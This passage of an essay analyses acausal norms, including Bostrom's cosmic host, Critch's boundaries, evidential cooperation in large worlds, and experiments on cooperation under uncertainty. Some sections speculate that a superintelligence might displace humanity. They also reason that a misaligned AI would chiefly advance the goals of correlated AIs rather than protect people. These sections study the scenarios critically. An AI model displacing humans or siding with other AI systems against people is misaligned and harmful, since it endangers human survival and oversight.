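In their earlier exchange about joint goals, Critch replied that civilisations would first have to agree how to combine their values. He also argued that even a very simple joint goal would have to pass a check that no coalition of civilisations could overthrow it, which is again a question about the limits between groups. This is a good reason to expect some kind of rules among parties strong enough to negotiate or rebel.

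Maximising the product of the parties' values would ensure that every party gets something, whereas maximising the sum might not. But either formula protects only the parties whose values it includes.

### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, starts with the most powerful beings instead of agents in general. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of everything that exists. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, beings simulating our world, or a god.

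He thinks the host probably exists, since it could exist in several separate ways. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite or immense, it very likely contains advanced civilisations, and some physical theories imply many other universes. Humans could also create a member of the host by building superintelligence.

Cosmic norms are the norms such a host would uphold, and Bostrom describes several ways they could form. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might all end up with similar values. Members could also develop norms by interacting, as people do, or, if they can't meet, by modeling one another's choices and acting accordingly. Even enemies might want a common norm, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. But Bostrom allows that the host's members could be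 uncoordinated or in conflict, in which case there might be few norms to obey.

His prudential reason for respecting cosmic norms is that the host could affect us or things we care about. It could do this without reaching Earth. If we care about what happens in a region the host controls, it can base its actions there on its model of how we act here.

He also offers moral reasons. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality is, or the host might know more about morality than we do, as it would about nearly everything else. We might also owe it some deference. If everyone else in a shared sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to get your way. But the analogy supports small sacrifices better than large ones, since a duty to put up with a cold night doesn't imply a duty to leave a moving train to give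 the others more room.

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, guesses that cosmic norms require us to avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, to support cooperation, to secure resources and later place them under those norms' control, and to be modest. He also suggests, with a question mark, preventing existential risk and building AI.

These guesses differ from Critch's proposal in whom they protect. Critch's rule protects whoever is inside a boundary, while a rule against harming what the host cares about protects the townspeople only if the host cares about them or about something their deaths would damage. Bostrom thinks the host might care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control, but this is speculation about an unknown being.

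### What the host may want from humanity

Bostrom tentatively suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence. People know little about cosmic norms, often lack any motive to follow them, and have almost no power beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could be better at working out the norms and acting on them. If it were fully aligned with the host, it would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this, so the host would risk little by letting humans create it.

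He then considers when the host would want superintelligence built. A century's delay is negligible on an astronomical scale, though the host might care about the people who die in the meantime. It is very unclear whether the host would like a later superintelligence better. The clearest consideration is that most delays raise the chance that nobody ever builds one, because humanity could go extinct or stagnate permanently first.

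Some pauses are more likely than others to become permanent. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a developer with a year's lead waits six months to check its safety mechanisms, and competitors catching up limit how long it can wait. In the other, world leaders ban all advanced AI models for six months. That ban could become permanent, because opinion may harden and the agencies enforcing it may grow. He thinks the host would mind the ban more. The host may prefer that people solve the alignment problem first, if the delay doesn't add much risk of permanent failure and the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host.

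Bostrom presents these points as one set of considerations, not as an overall verdict on AI policy. But if he is right, cosmic norms may not chiefly protect human survival. Human extinction before superintelligence would frustrate the host's aims, but this reason for it to want humans alive disappears once a cooperative superintelligence exists. If the superintelligence then displaced humanity, the host might still have everything it wanted, although this would be an existential catastrophe for humans. The norms could even conflict with a long global ban on advanced AI, which some people would choose in order to avoid extinction.

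The same draft contains some reasons for hope. Bostrom thinks cosmic norms may let each civilisation use part of its resources for its own purposes, which could include keeping its founders alive and well, though the civilisation might not want to do this.

### A minimal set of norms

A 2026 LessWrong analysis lists the assumptions this picture requires. Advanced minds must be rational in something like our sense, and some of them must be able to coordinate on a vast scale. They must have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

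Many advanced civilisations may fail to meet these conditions. Some might hide for fear of attack or have no interest in what happens elsewhere. Others might lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If the host is only a small part of all advanced civilisations, the writer argues, there is less reason to treat its preferences as morally binding, although following them might still be prudent. The writer also distinguishes norms from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort. Because the host is so much more powerful than humanity, much of what looks like a norm could be domination.

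Since Bostrom's 2024 draft contains little about the content of cosmic norms, the analysis offers a minimal set that cooperative, reflective agents might share.

| Norm | What it asks |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate beliefs | Keep a true and updateable picture of the world, and avoid self-deception |
| Impartiality | Give some moral weight to every being that matters morally |
| Priority to suffering | Prevent extreme suffering before pursuing mild pleasures |
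| Cooperation | Seek compromises with other agents in proportion to how strongly one's choices are linked with theirs |
| Caution | Prefer reversible options, and avoid destroying value irreversibly |

Of these norms, caution matters most for existential catastrophe. Extinction and a permanent loss of control are both irreversible, so caution covers them even when they happen by accident or gradually, cases that a rule about boundaries largely misses. Giving priority to suffering covers cruelty well but extinction badly, because a painless extinction would cause no suffering and would prevent all future human suffering. This is a concern if that norm is the easiest to agree on, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Acausal normalcy* guessed. The commenter had reached conclusions similar to Critch's through evidential cooperation in large worlds.

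The analysis also contains the stronger claim that any rational agent that is uncertain about its situation in a large cosmos would have instrumental reasons to adopt the whole set. This is plausible for accurate beliefs and caution, which are useful for almost any plan. But impartiality and concern about suffering require an agent to give things up for others, and an agent that cares about nobody else gains from doing so only if others reciprocate. The set looks widely acceptable partly because its author asked what cooperative agents would accept.

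### If misaligned AIs set the norms

If misaligned AIs make up much of the population, as Dai suspected, the agents with the most influence might have little interest in kindness. The same could be true if the civilisations that grab resources most aggressively end up controlling most of them, as another LessWrong commenter expected.

Bostrom considers what such a host would want from us, which depends on how AI development goes wrong. Most alignment failures might produce AIs with the same goal. A host made up of those AIs might then prefer our AI to be misaligned too, since it would share their goal. If failures instead produce many competing goals that all demand huge resources, the host may prefer that we solve alignment, because humans are easier to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, while an AI that values every galaxy equally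 would be indifferent and so has less reason to settle for a modest share.

Two misaligned AIs with similar power might well respect each other's boundaries to avoid war, but a treaty between them would not protect the humans already living inside one AI's territory. Critch expects widely shared norms to be tolerant, leaving each population somewhat free to explore its own idea of goodness. Such tolerance protects a small civilisation from a crusading neighbour. It might also stop outsiders from intervening when a ruler mistreats the beings under its control, as national sovereignty sometimes does on Earth.

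Facts about the cosmos that humans don't know could make the norms even stranger, as in the earlier example of a norm against logarithmic spirals. An extra rule like that would be mostly harmless to people, because they could avoid making spirals and the rule against killing would still protect them. An unknown norm would be dangerous if it conflicted with human survival and outweighed the norms that favour survival.

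### Those with nothing to offer

The usual selfish argument for treating others well is that they will then treat you well. A LessWrong reviewer pointed out that this argument matters less to agents that have little to fear from others, and that humans may not be advanced enough to count among the "others". A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposed that the common answer to whether exploiting powerless sentient beings without limit is good or bad would be "good".

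Another commenter on the same essay thought that coordination norms make sense between parties whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and wanted a better reason to think they extend to grass. Critch agreed that grass deserves much less protection than people, but he objected to rounding its value down to zero. That distinction could matter for humans, who might be as weak as grass next to a superintelligence. But other goals would easily outweigh a very small value whenever protecting humans meant giving up more than a little.

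Critch's main reason for thinking such norms would protect the powerless is a kind of "cosmic insurance contract". Any being might lose its power one day, so beings in general would want a norm of mercy towards the powerless and expect others to want it too. He is less confident of this norm than of "stealing is bad".

Whether an agent benefits from a norm of mercy depends on how likely it is to end up powerless. Suppose a powerful agent gains 1 unit by exploiting a powerless one, which loses 100. Under the norm, an agent with probability *p* of ending up powerless expects to save 100*p* units and give up 1 − *p*, so it benefits if *p* is more than 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent whose risk is above that threshold should therefore support mercy, provided that its support makes others more likely to show mercy in return. An agent with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its power would be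 worse off under the norm, because it would expect to save a hundredth of a unit and give up almost a whole one.

So the argument is strongest for those who are least secure. The general's army could lose the next battle, and he may be a captive himself within a year. A superintelligence that has taken full control of its region has much less to insure against. Bostrom makes the related point that some prudential reasons for keeping norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

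Agents could also support a narrower norm that protects only agents like themselves. A superintelligence might worry about meeting a stronger superintelligence but know that it will never be human. It would then have a selfish reason to support a norm of sparing weaker superintelligences, but not to extend that norm to people. A norm of sparing all weaker agents is simpler, which may help it as a focal point, but the narrower norm restricts powerful agents less.

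Critch argued that even a dominant civilisation should stay uncertain. It may be living in a simulation, or in what he calls a vivarium, a contained world whose keepers watch how it treats sentient life. It may also eventually meet aliens who will judge it by its record. A superintelligence could find either possibility hard to rule out. Both give it reason to worry about someone stronger, but this is a reason for mercy only if the stronger party disapproves of cruelty. The commenter who had proposed exploitation remarked that no powerful outsiders have intervened on Earth so far.

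The weak don't have to rely entirely on the self-interest of the strong. Bostrom accepts that powerful actors have more influence over norms, but notes that norms protecting the weak can still arise. One elite faction may offer ordinary people a deal to win their support against another, or altruistic people may push for such a norm. Those who care about the weak can also help them directly with their own resources. He mentions the possibility of a cosmic welfare norm that would give beings like us a small budget of our own, and hopes that a modest amount of concern would be enough for all lesser beings. The strong might have to give up very little, since a galactic civilisation could support everyone on Earth with a tiny fraction of its resources. But an altruist in a distant galaxy can't feed or defend anyone here, so humans would need whoever holds power nearby to care about them.

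## How strong a reason an agent would have to comply

The general may accept that a rule against killing captives covers the townspeople and still ask why he should follow it. Pity, the law or fear of a trial may be reason enough. Acausal reasoning could give him another reason, whose strength depends on how much his choice reveals about other agents' choices and how much he cares what they do.

### The condition for cooperating

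Suppose each of two agents can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. An evidential reasoner who cooperates expects P(other cooperates, given that I do) × *b* − *c*. One who defects expects P(other cooperates, given that I don't) × *b*. Cooperating is therefore better when

[P(other cooperates, given that I do) − P(other cooperates, given that I don't)] × *b* > *c*.

The difference in brackets is the correlation. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the agent gains from cooperating only if the correlation exceeds one third. With the near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma it was 0.8, so the agent would gain 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 by cooperating. With a stranger whose chance of cooperating rises only from 50% to 60%, the correlation is 0.1, so the agent would lose 0.7.

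Being sure that others will comply is not a reason to comply. If the other agent is 95% likely to cooperate whether you cooperate or defect, you do better by defecting. An evidential reasoner could therefore have no motive to follow a norm even if it is universal and well known.

The correlation only has to exceed *c*/*b*, which is very small when *b* is much larger than *c*, as in Lewis's game. But *b* has to be a benefit to the agent who is choosing, so another commander's mercy adds to the general's *b* only if it protects something he values. This limits how promising the low threshold is for norms against atrocity, even though sparing people often requires little of the killers and matters far more to the victims.

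### From two agents to many

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, applies this reasoning to the whole universe. Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who think about such choices much as we do. Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art could relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little art. If the two think alike, each one's generosity is evidence that the other will be generous too.

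Oesterheld uses a game for twenty people to illustrate how the number of players affects the reason to cooperate. A player who cooperates gives each of the other nineteen $2, while a player who defects keeps $5. If your cooperating raises each other player's chance of cooperating by Δ, you give up $5 and expect to gain $38Δ. Cooperating therefore pays if Δ is more than 5/38, or about 13%. With only one other player, it would never pay, even if that player were a perfect copy of you. With a million others, a Δ of three in a million would be enough.

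*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies by supporters of the idea, argues similarly that a small influence on each agent can add up to a large one. It quotes Oesterheld's comparison with a box of a million balls. If each ball has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls.

In the twenty-person game, however, one act gives everybody the full $2. A civilisation with one galaxy can't devote all of it to each of a million different values. Suppose instead that each agent's cooperation produces a total benefit of *b*, spread evenly over the values of *n* other agents. Cooperation by each of them then gives you *b*/*n*, so your expected gain from cooperating is *n* × Δ × *b*/*n* = Δ*b*, which doesn't depend on *n*. The table compares the two cases when *b* is 3 and *c* is 1.

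| Number of other agents | Correlation needed if each act gives everyone 3 | Correlation needed if each act gives 3 in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 19 | 1.8% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003% | 33% |

When agents spread their help like this, a vast world does not make up for weak average correlation. If your correlation is 0.9 with one agent in a hundred and zero with the rest, the average is 0.009, and you would give up 1 to gain 0.027.

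Cooperators could avoid this by helping only one another. If the correlated 1% did so, each would give up 1 and expect to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Oesterheld argues that you benefit in return only when you help other superrational cooperators. But an agent would have to know what those cooperators value without having met any of them.

The *n* also doesn't cancel when one act serves many values at once. Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives the example of someone whose view of suffering is ten times as common among distant agents as their idea of a good future. If the agents who share only the view of suffering are half as correlated with that person, cooperation makes work against suffering five times as valuable. Refraining from killing may likewise be a better candidate for cooperation than a gift of paperclips, because a massacre is bad according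 to many different values.

### Agents with the same values

The calculation so far includes only your own sacrifice. If you care about outcomes everywhere, you should also count the sacrifices of distant agents who share your values, because your cooperation is evidence that they will cooperate too.

Suppose a billion agents hold your values and a billion hold other values. Each agent who cooperates lowers the payoff to its own values by 1 and raises the payoff to the other values by 3. If you cooperate, the chance of cooperation rises by *s* among agents who share your values and by *r* among those who don't. Your values then gain 3*r* billion and lose *s* billion, and your own sacrifice of 1 hardly affects the total. You should cooperate if *r*/*s* is more than one third.

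If *r* is 0.2% and *s* is 0.3%, your values gain 6 million and lose 3 million, so cooperating benefits your values overall despite the tiny correlations. If *r* is 20% and *s* is 90%, your values gain 600 million and lose 900 million, so cooperating harms them overall, even though strangers are a hundred times more correlated with you than in the first case. A large world can therefore make up for weak correlation with everyone, but not for correlation that is much weaker with strangers than with agents who share your values.

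Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, derives the general version of this result. In a large population, doubts about whether other agents reason in the right way matter only if they are greater for agents with some values than for agents with others. Cooperation still requires the agents' choices to be correlated. Treutlein proves that if the choices are independent, the only equilibria are Nash equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In this model, that means each agent pursues only its own values.

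The amount an agent should give away also falls quickly as *r*/*s* falls. In one of Treutlein's examples, two equally common kinds of agent divide their resources between their own values and the other kind's, and value grows with the square root of the resources spent. Under the best symmetrical agreement, each agent gives away ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of its resources, where ρ = *r*/*s*, and gains √(1 + ρ²) − 1 by its own values compared with no cooperation.

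| Correlation with strangers, relative to agents who share your values | Share of resources given away | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 41% |
| One third | 10% | 5% |
| One tenth | 1% | 0.5% |

Treutlein calls this fall a "double decrease", and finds that it is slower when the value of extra resources diminishes faster.

Finnveden guesses that the ratio is at least one tenth for people with different values. At one tenth, helping is worthwhile only if the other side gains more than ten times what the helper gives up. Sparing a town could easily pass this test, as could Oesterheld's exchange of 1 for 100, but sharing a galaxy evenly with strangers probably would not.

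### The causal reply and the argument from twins

Causal decision theorists reject the condition. They would use the same probability on both sides, so the difference would be zero and no benefit, however large, would justify any sacrifice.

A popular argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma imagines the players as twins. Like Hofstadter's reasoning, it holds that equally rational players will choose alike, so they should choose the better of the matching outcomes. The game theorist Ken Binmore, a well-known critic of the argument, objects that it treats a prediction about rational players as a choice open to them. Rational players choose alike because each does whatever is rational, so if defecting is rational, they choose alike by both defecting. A player who considers cooperating is then considering a mistake, and the other player's rationality is no reason to expect him to make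 the same one.

This is a serious problem for pure superrationality, where shared rationality is the only link between the players. It is less of a problem for near-copies, who would also tend to make the same mistakes. Oesterheld separates these cases with two versions of the twenty-person game. In one, the players know only that they are all highly rational, and in the other they know that they think similarly about strange problems like this one. Distant civilisations are more likely to share good reasoning than to have similar brains, so Binmore's position is a bigger problem for acausal norms than for cooperation between copies.

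The causal view also has difficulties. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* includes a case by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which you may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy, and she is right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that you would buy both, so at least one box contains money. A causal reasoner so thinks at least one of the boxes is worth $1.50 or more on average, and buys it. But the box a buyer picks contains money only a quarter of the time, so buyers lose 25 cents on average.

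Suppose a medical condition makes some people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would still be evidence of having the condition, so evidential reasoning seems to count against it, even though abstaining wouldn't help. Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that a person can notice the desire to smoke, after which the act of smoking gives them no further evidence about their health. But by the same argument, an agent that notices its own inclination to cooperate may already have learned most of what its choice could reveal about similar agents. Scott Buresh reasoned much like this before he defected in Hofstadter's game.

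An agent may also be unsure whether the evidential or the causal view is right. The same list, written by supporters of ECL, describes an argument by MacAskill and colleagues called the evidentialist's wager. If the evidential view is true, an agent's choice is evidence about the choices of a vast number of similar agents, so much more is at stake than if the causal view is true. Someone who gives the evidential view a 1% chance, and thinks the stakes would be a million times higher if it were true, would let it decide nearly everything. These supporters are uncomfortable with betting on a view one finds absurd, but they don't think anyone should be that confident in the causal view.

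A large universe multiplies the losses of agents who share your values as well as the gains from strangers. The wager therefore favours cooperating only if your correlation with strangers is strong enough relative to your correlation with agents who share your values.

### How far correlation reaches

Gloor (2017) explains in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* why agents' decisions might be correlated even when the agents aren't exact copies. Two deterministic reasoners who use the same method in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions. The situations need to match only in ways that affect the decision, such as the payoffs the agents expect, and not in details like the colour of a button. If one commander fears reprisals and another doesn't, each one's choice is therefore poor evidence of the other's, even if their characters are alike.

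Finnveden gives arguments on both sides about whether your decision to act on ECL is evidence of what agents with different values will decide. The case for ECL is much the same whatever you value, so your decision may be equally good evidence about everyone who considers it. But you already know something about how people in general respond to such arguments, so your decision may mainly be evidence about people who are especially similar to you, and they may well share your values.

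In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler is more pessimistic. Buhler thinks agents' decisions are correlated only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. People are so sensitive to mood, and to who is presenting an argument, that the same person's decisions on different days might not be correlated.

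A person's decisions before lunch correlate more closely with her own decisions after lunch than with those of an alien who uses the same decision theory. Buhler compares this with animals, which look alike more often because of common ancestry than because of convergent evolution. Common origins also shape values, so the agents correlated with you will mostly want what you want, which leaves little to trade.

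Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, which makes it seem more fragile than it is. Even a slight rise in the other agent's chance of cooperating gives you some reason to cooperate. Incidental influences such as mood or lunch would also weaken your correlation with agents who share your values. They therefore need not lower the ratio that matters in a large world, which compares your correlation with agents who have different values to your correlation with those who share yours. The argument from common origins does lower this ratio, so it is more damaging. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, likewise thinks that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. DiGiovanni doubts that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably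 even advanced superintelligences.

Buhler also argues that people can't know what their distant counterparts value, and so can't know how to help them. This is a bigger problem for trades than for a rule against killing, which an agent can follow without knowing what its counterparts value.

Agents with different options may disagree about what counts as cooperating. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that they could all make the same abstract commitment to benefit the group's combined values. A commenter replied that intending to do something doesn't guarantee that your future self will do it. Your future self will face a specific decision, which is evidence mainly about agents in the same situation. For example, a general could have sincerely committed to mercy as a young officer. When he is later outside a town deciding whether to spare it, with his own orders and losses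 to consider, fewer agents share his situation, so his choice is evidence about fewer of them.

### Once an agent knows that it is strong

In ECL, a powerful agent can have a reason to help the people at its mercy even though they can't repay it. Oesterheld argues that it can be worth helping agents who can't help you, because your choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. If each helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, Bob helps Alice and Charlie helps Bob. All three gain, even though no two of them help each other.

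This could give even a dominant civilisation a reason for mercy. Suppose a civilisation values paperclips and completely controls its galaxy. It has nothing to fear from the weaker species there, but in other galaxies those who value paperclips may be the weak ones. If its mercy is evidence that powerful agents elsewhere will be merciful, it can expect more paperclips overall by showing mercy. This reason holds even though the civilisation knows it is strong, provided that it cares about paperclips everywhere and not only about its own safety, and that its choice is correlated with those of powerful agents who don't care about paperclips.

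An agent loses this reason once it learns what the others have done. As Finnveden notes, people who use evidential decision theory can only influence things they haven't yet learned about. If the general receives a reliable report that the enemy commander has killed his captives, both probabilities in the condition become zero. If the report is that he spared them, both become one. Either way, the difference between the probabilities is zero, and the general has only his ordinary reasons left.

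Even without receiving information from distant galaxies, a superintelligence might predict events there so well that its own choice would give it little further evidence about them. Greater knowledge would then make an agent better at working out acausal norms but weaken its evidential reason to follow them.

### Updateless reasoning

Updateless reasoning is meant to restore the motive. An updateless agent that has learned its position still follows the policy it would have chosen before learning it.

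In the earlier insurance example, a strong agent gained 1 unit by exploiting a weak one, which lost 100. Two agents who were equally likely to be strong or weak would want a shared policy of mercy before learning their positions. Whoever turned out to be strong could then gain 1 unit by abandoning the policy, but an updateless agent would keep to it.

The most obvious drawback of complying is that the strong agent gives up a guaranteed gain when nobody can reward it any longer. The loss is 1 unit here, but it could be a galaxy. The agent must also decide how much of its knowledge to ignore. A superintelligence could choose its policy as if it might have been a human, or it could reason that it was never going to be one. This choice may determine whether the probability it assigns to being weak exceeds the 1% threshold for supporting mercy, and so whether it protects anyone.

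Updatelessness can also do harm. A policy of carrying out threats may look beneficial in advance because it frightens others into giving way. An updateless agent would then carry out a threat even after it had failed, harming both itself and its victim. Finnveden worries that people could make unwise commitments if they believe they are in a race to commit first. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also acknowledges that nobody seems to agree on exactly what "updateless decision theory" refers to.

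An agent that already knows it is strong has little reason to become updateless about that fact. Oesterheld points out that in some problems a causal reasoner would alter itself to stop reasoning causally. It would do so because of what the change would cause, for example if someone was about to examine it and reward it for the change. No distant civilisation will examine it, so updateless reasoning can motivate mercy mainly in agents that were updateless from the start.

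### Whether the agent cares about distant places

ECL also assumes that agents care about what happens in places they can never reach, which Finnveden calls having "universe-wide" values. If someone with such values could have a large enough impact on unreachable regions, that impact would dominate their choices. Agents in those regions must also care about what happens here, since, as Oesterheld notes, we can't benefit agents who don't care about our part of the universe.

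The general may want victory, promotion and a safe return to his family. Mercy in another galaxy affects none of these, so it gives him no reason to comply, however strongly choices there correlate with his own. Many people have mixed values, and Finnveden suggests that the part of a person that cares about the whole universe could bargain with the rest. Someone who cared a little about distant captives would then have a reason to spare people when doing so required little sacrifice, though perhaps not when it risked losing the war.

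The general cares about his own soldiers, some of whom may be prisoners of the enemy, so he would benefit from the enemy commander's mercy. The two men may also think alike. But Oesterheld expects superrationality to have few implications for dealings between agents on Earth. People usually have other evidence about one another, such as reputation and past conduct, so their own choices add little evidence about what others will do. They can also bargain, retaliate and exchange prisoners, which gives causal reasoners a motive to cooperate too.

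Evidential reasoning may be more useful on Earth when many similar people must act separately. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) examines problems such as voting, where many contributions together produce a good outcome but a single one often makes no difference. The usual argument against contributing counts only the effects that depend on one's own act.

Ten soldiers who must each decide overnight whether to join a firing squad have a similar problem. If one man's refusal is evidence that each of the other nine is 20 percentage points more likely to refuse, he should expect 1.8 more refusals among them if he refuses than if he joins. An evidential reasoner would count these as a reason to refuse, even if his own absence would save nobody, but a causal reasoner would not.

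### Which agents have a strong reason

Acausal reasoning gives the strongest motive to comply to people who accept evidential or updateless reasoning, care about outcomes everywhere, and can help other values with little sacrifice of their own. Such altruists are unlikely to order a massacre, and even their expected gain is limited. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports Oesterheld's estimate that acting on evidential cooperation is about as good for his values as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5.

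Those who commit atrocities are usually more like the general. They care mainly about their own side, they know who holds power, and they may never have considered what distant agents would do. They might still follow the ordinary moral rule that acausal norms resemble, but not for acausal reasons.

People who risk catastrophe while competing also have little acausal reason to stop. Finnveden doubts that rivalry between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is best understood as a conflict between universe-wide values. ECL would therefore do little to persuade either side to give up a lead.

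A rare exception might be someone who wanted to end humanity to prevent suffering throughout the universe, since this person would care about what happens elsewhere. Finnveden thinks that people focused on preventing suffering and people focused on creating good futures have reason to help one another. Destroying everything the other group hoped for would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere would be just as ruthless towards efforts to prevent suffering. But this could restrain the person only if they accepted the theory.

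A misaligned AI is the most plausible dangerous agent with a strong acausal motive. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, it might want them in every galaxy, and it might also reason evidentially. But Finnveden expects human decisions to be less correlated with those of distant misaligned AIs than with those of aliens, because AI minds and the choices they face probably differ more from ours. A misaligned AI's decisions would probably be more strongly correlated with those of other AIs. It would then have acausal reasons mostly to promote those AIs' goals, and to protect people only if some of the agents it was correlated with wanted people protected.

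## What experiments and the history of atrocity show

An evidential reason to cooperate disappears once you learn what the other player has done. People who reason acausally should therefore sometimes cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's move, but defect once they know it, whatever it is. Experiments have found this pattern, though it also has simpler explanations.

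### Before and after learning the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had Princeton undergraduates play a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different person. In some games the students didn't know the other player's move. In others, the experimenters told them whether the other player had defected or cooperated. The students defected 97% of the time against a known defector and 84% against a known cooperator, but only 63% when they didn't know the other player's move.

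This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, the rule that if you would choose the same option whichever of two things is true, you should also choose it before finding out which one is. The rate of defection against an unknown move should therefore have been between 84% and 97%.

The students cooperated 37% of the time when the other player's move was hidden, but only 16% of the time when they knew the other player had cooperated. So about 21 percentage points of cooperation depended on not knowing, as evidential reasoning would predict. Kindness alone doesn't explain the difference, because cooperating benefits the other player whether or not the student knows their move. Nor does a wish to return favours, which should make students cooperate most with a known cooperator.

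*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) lists these results alongside four later experiments, by Croson, by Li and Taplin, by Busemeyer and colleagues, and by Hristova and Grinberg. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds another. The last column shows how far defection fell below the lower of the two known-move rates when the other player's move was hidden.

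| Experiment | Defection when the other defected | Defection when the other cooperated | Defection when the move was hidden | Fall, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Croson | 67% | 32% | 30% | 2 |
| Li and Taplin | 82% | 77% | 72% | 5 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% | 18 |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 97% | 93% | 88% | 5 |
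| Xin and colleagues | 80% | 70% | 64% | 6 |

The effect appears every time, but it is usually much smaller than in the original experiment and depends on the payoffs. *Brainwave Phase Stability* gives separate results for seven games whose averages match Li and Taplin's. In one game, players defected 63% of the time when the other player's move was hidden and at least 77% when they knew it. In three others, there was no violation.

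Shafir and Tversky explained their students' choices by saying that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility. A student who doesn't consider the other player's defection and cooperation separately may not notice that defecting gives a better result in both cases. The researchers didn't think the students had a theory of correlated choices, and they interpreted people's choices in Newcomb's problem in a similar way.

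A gambling experiment by the same two psychologists supports this explanation. Participants had an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and then decided whether to play again. Of those who knew they had won, 69% played again, as did 58% of those who knew they had lost. Only 37% did so when they didn't know the result. This is another fall of 21 points, in a gamble with no other player whose choice could have been correlated with theirs.

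Attempts to replicate the gambling result have had mixed success. In one, by Kühberger and colleagues, 48% played again without knowing the outcome, compared with 47% after a loss and 72% after a win, so there was no violation. Lambdin and Burdsal found a fall of only four points.

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, gives another reason to doubt that acausal reasoning is the whole explanation. She asked players what they expected the other player to do, instead of telling them, and found the disjunction effect even in a game that gave players no dilemma to reason their way out of.

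Xin and colleagues had 72 students each play 150 games against fictitious opponents the students believed were real. From the choices and response times, the researchers estimated the students' initial leaning towards one option and the strength of the deliberate preference that built up afterwards. The initial leaning towards cooperation was about the same when the opponent's move was hidden as when the students knew the opponent had cooperated. But the deliberate preference for defecting was weaker when the move was hidden than when they knew it, whether the opponent had cooperated or defected. Evidential reasoning could explain the weaker preference, but so could a failure to think through the possibilities.

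### Acting for the sake of good news

A more direct test would vary how much an act reveals while keeping its effects the same. Quattrone and Tversky (1984) did this in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* with an imaginary election. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about what would decide the result, either the turnout of each party's own supporters or the voters who supported neither party.

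A supporter's vote had the same negligible effect under both theories, but under the first it was also a sign that other supporters would vote. Students who read the first theory were more likely to say they would vote, which is what an evidential reasoner would do. However, they were reporting what they would do in an imaginary country, and real voters also have friends who ask whether they voted.

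The other experiment in the same paper makes this kind of reasoning look worse. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some had been told that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. Their tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart, though most denied having tried to change it. Holding an arm in water for longer doesn't improve anyone's heart, just as abstaining did no good in the earlier smoking example.

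People also seem to do this only when they can avoid noticing it. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants were told that speed at tracking dots on a screen was a sign of either high or low intelligence, then asked to track the dots as quickly as they could. Participants adjusted their speed to get the flattering result when the feedback was vague, but not when it was precise. If some everyday cooperation has the same source, explaining acausal reasoning to people could weaken that cooperation, because they would see that their choice has no effect on the others' choices. Scott Buresh and Sidney Nagel, who both understood Hofstadter's game very well, defected.

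People may also cooperate because they expect others to respond to a situation as they do. *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) tests this hypothesis, which is close to Hofstadter's hope. But someone who has already decided to cooperate may then assume that others will too, so a survey that finds cooperators more optimistic about others doesn't show whether the optimism or the decision came first.

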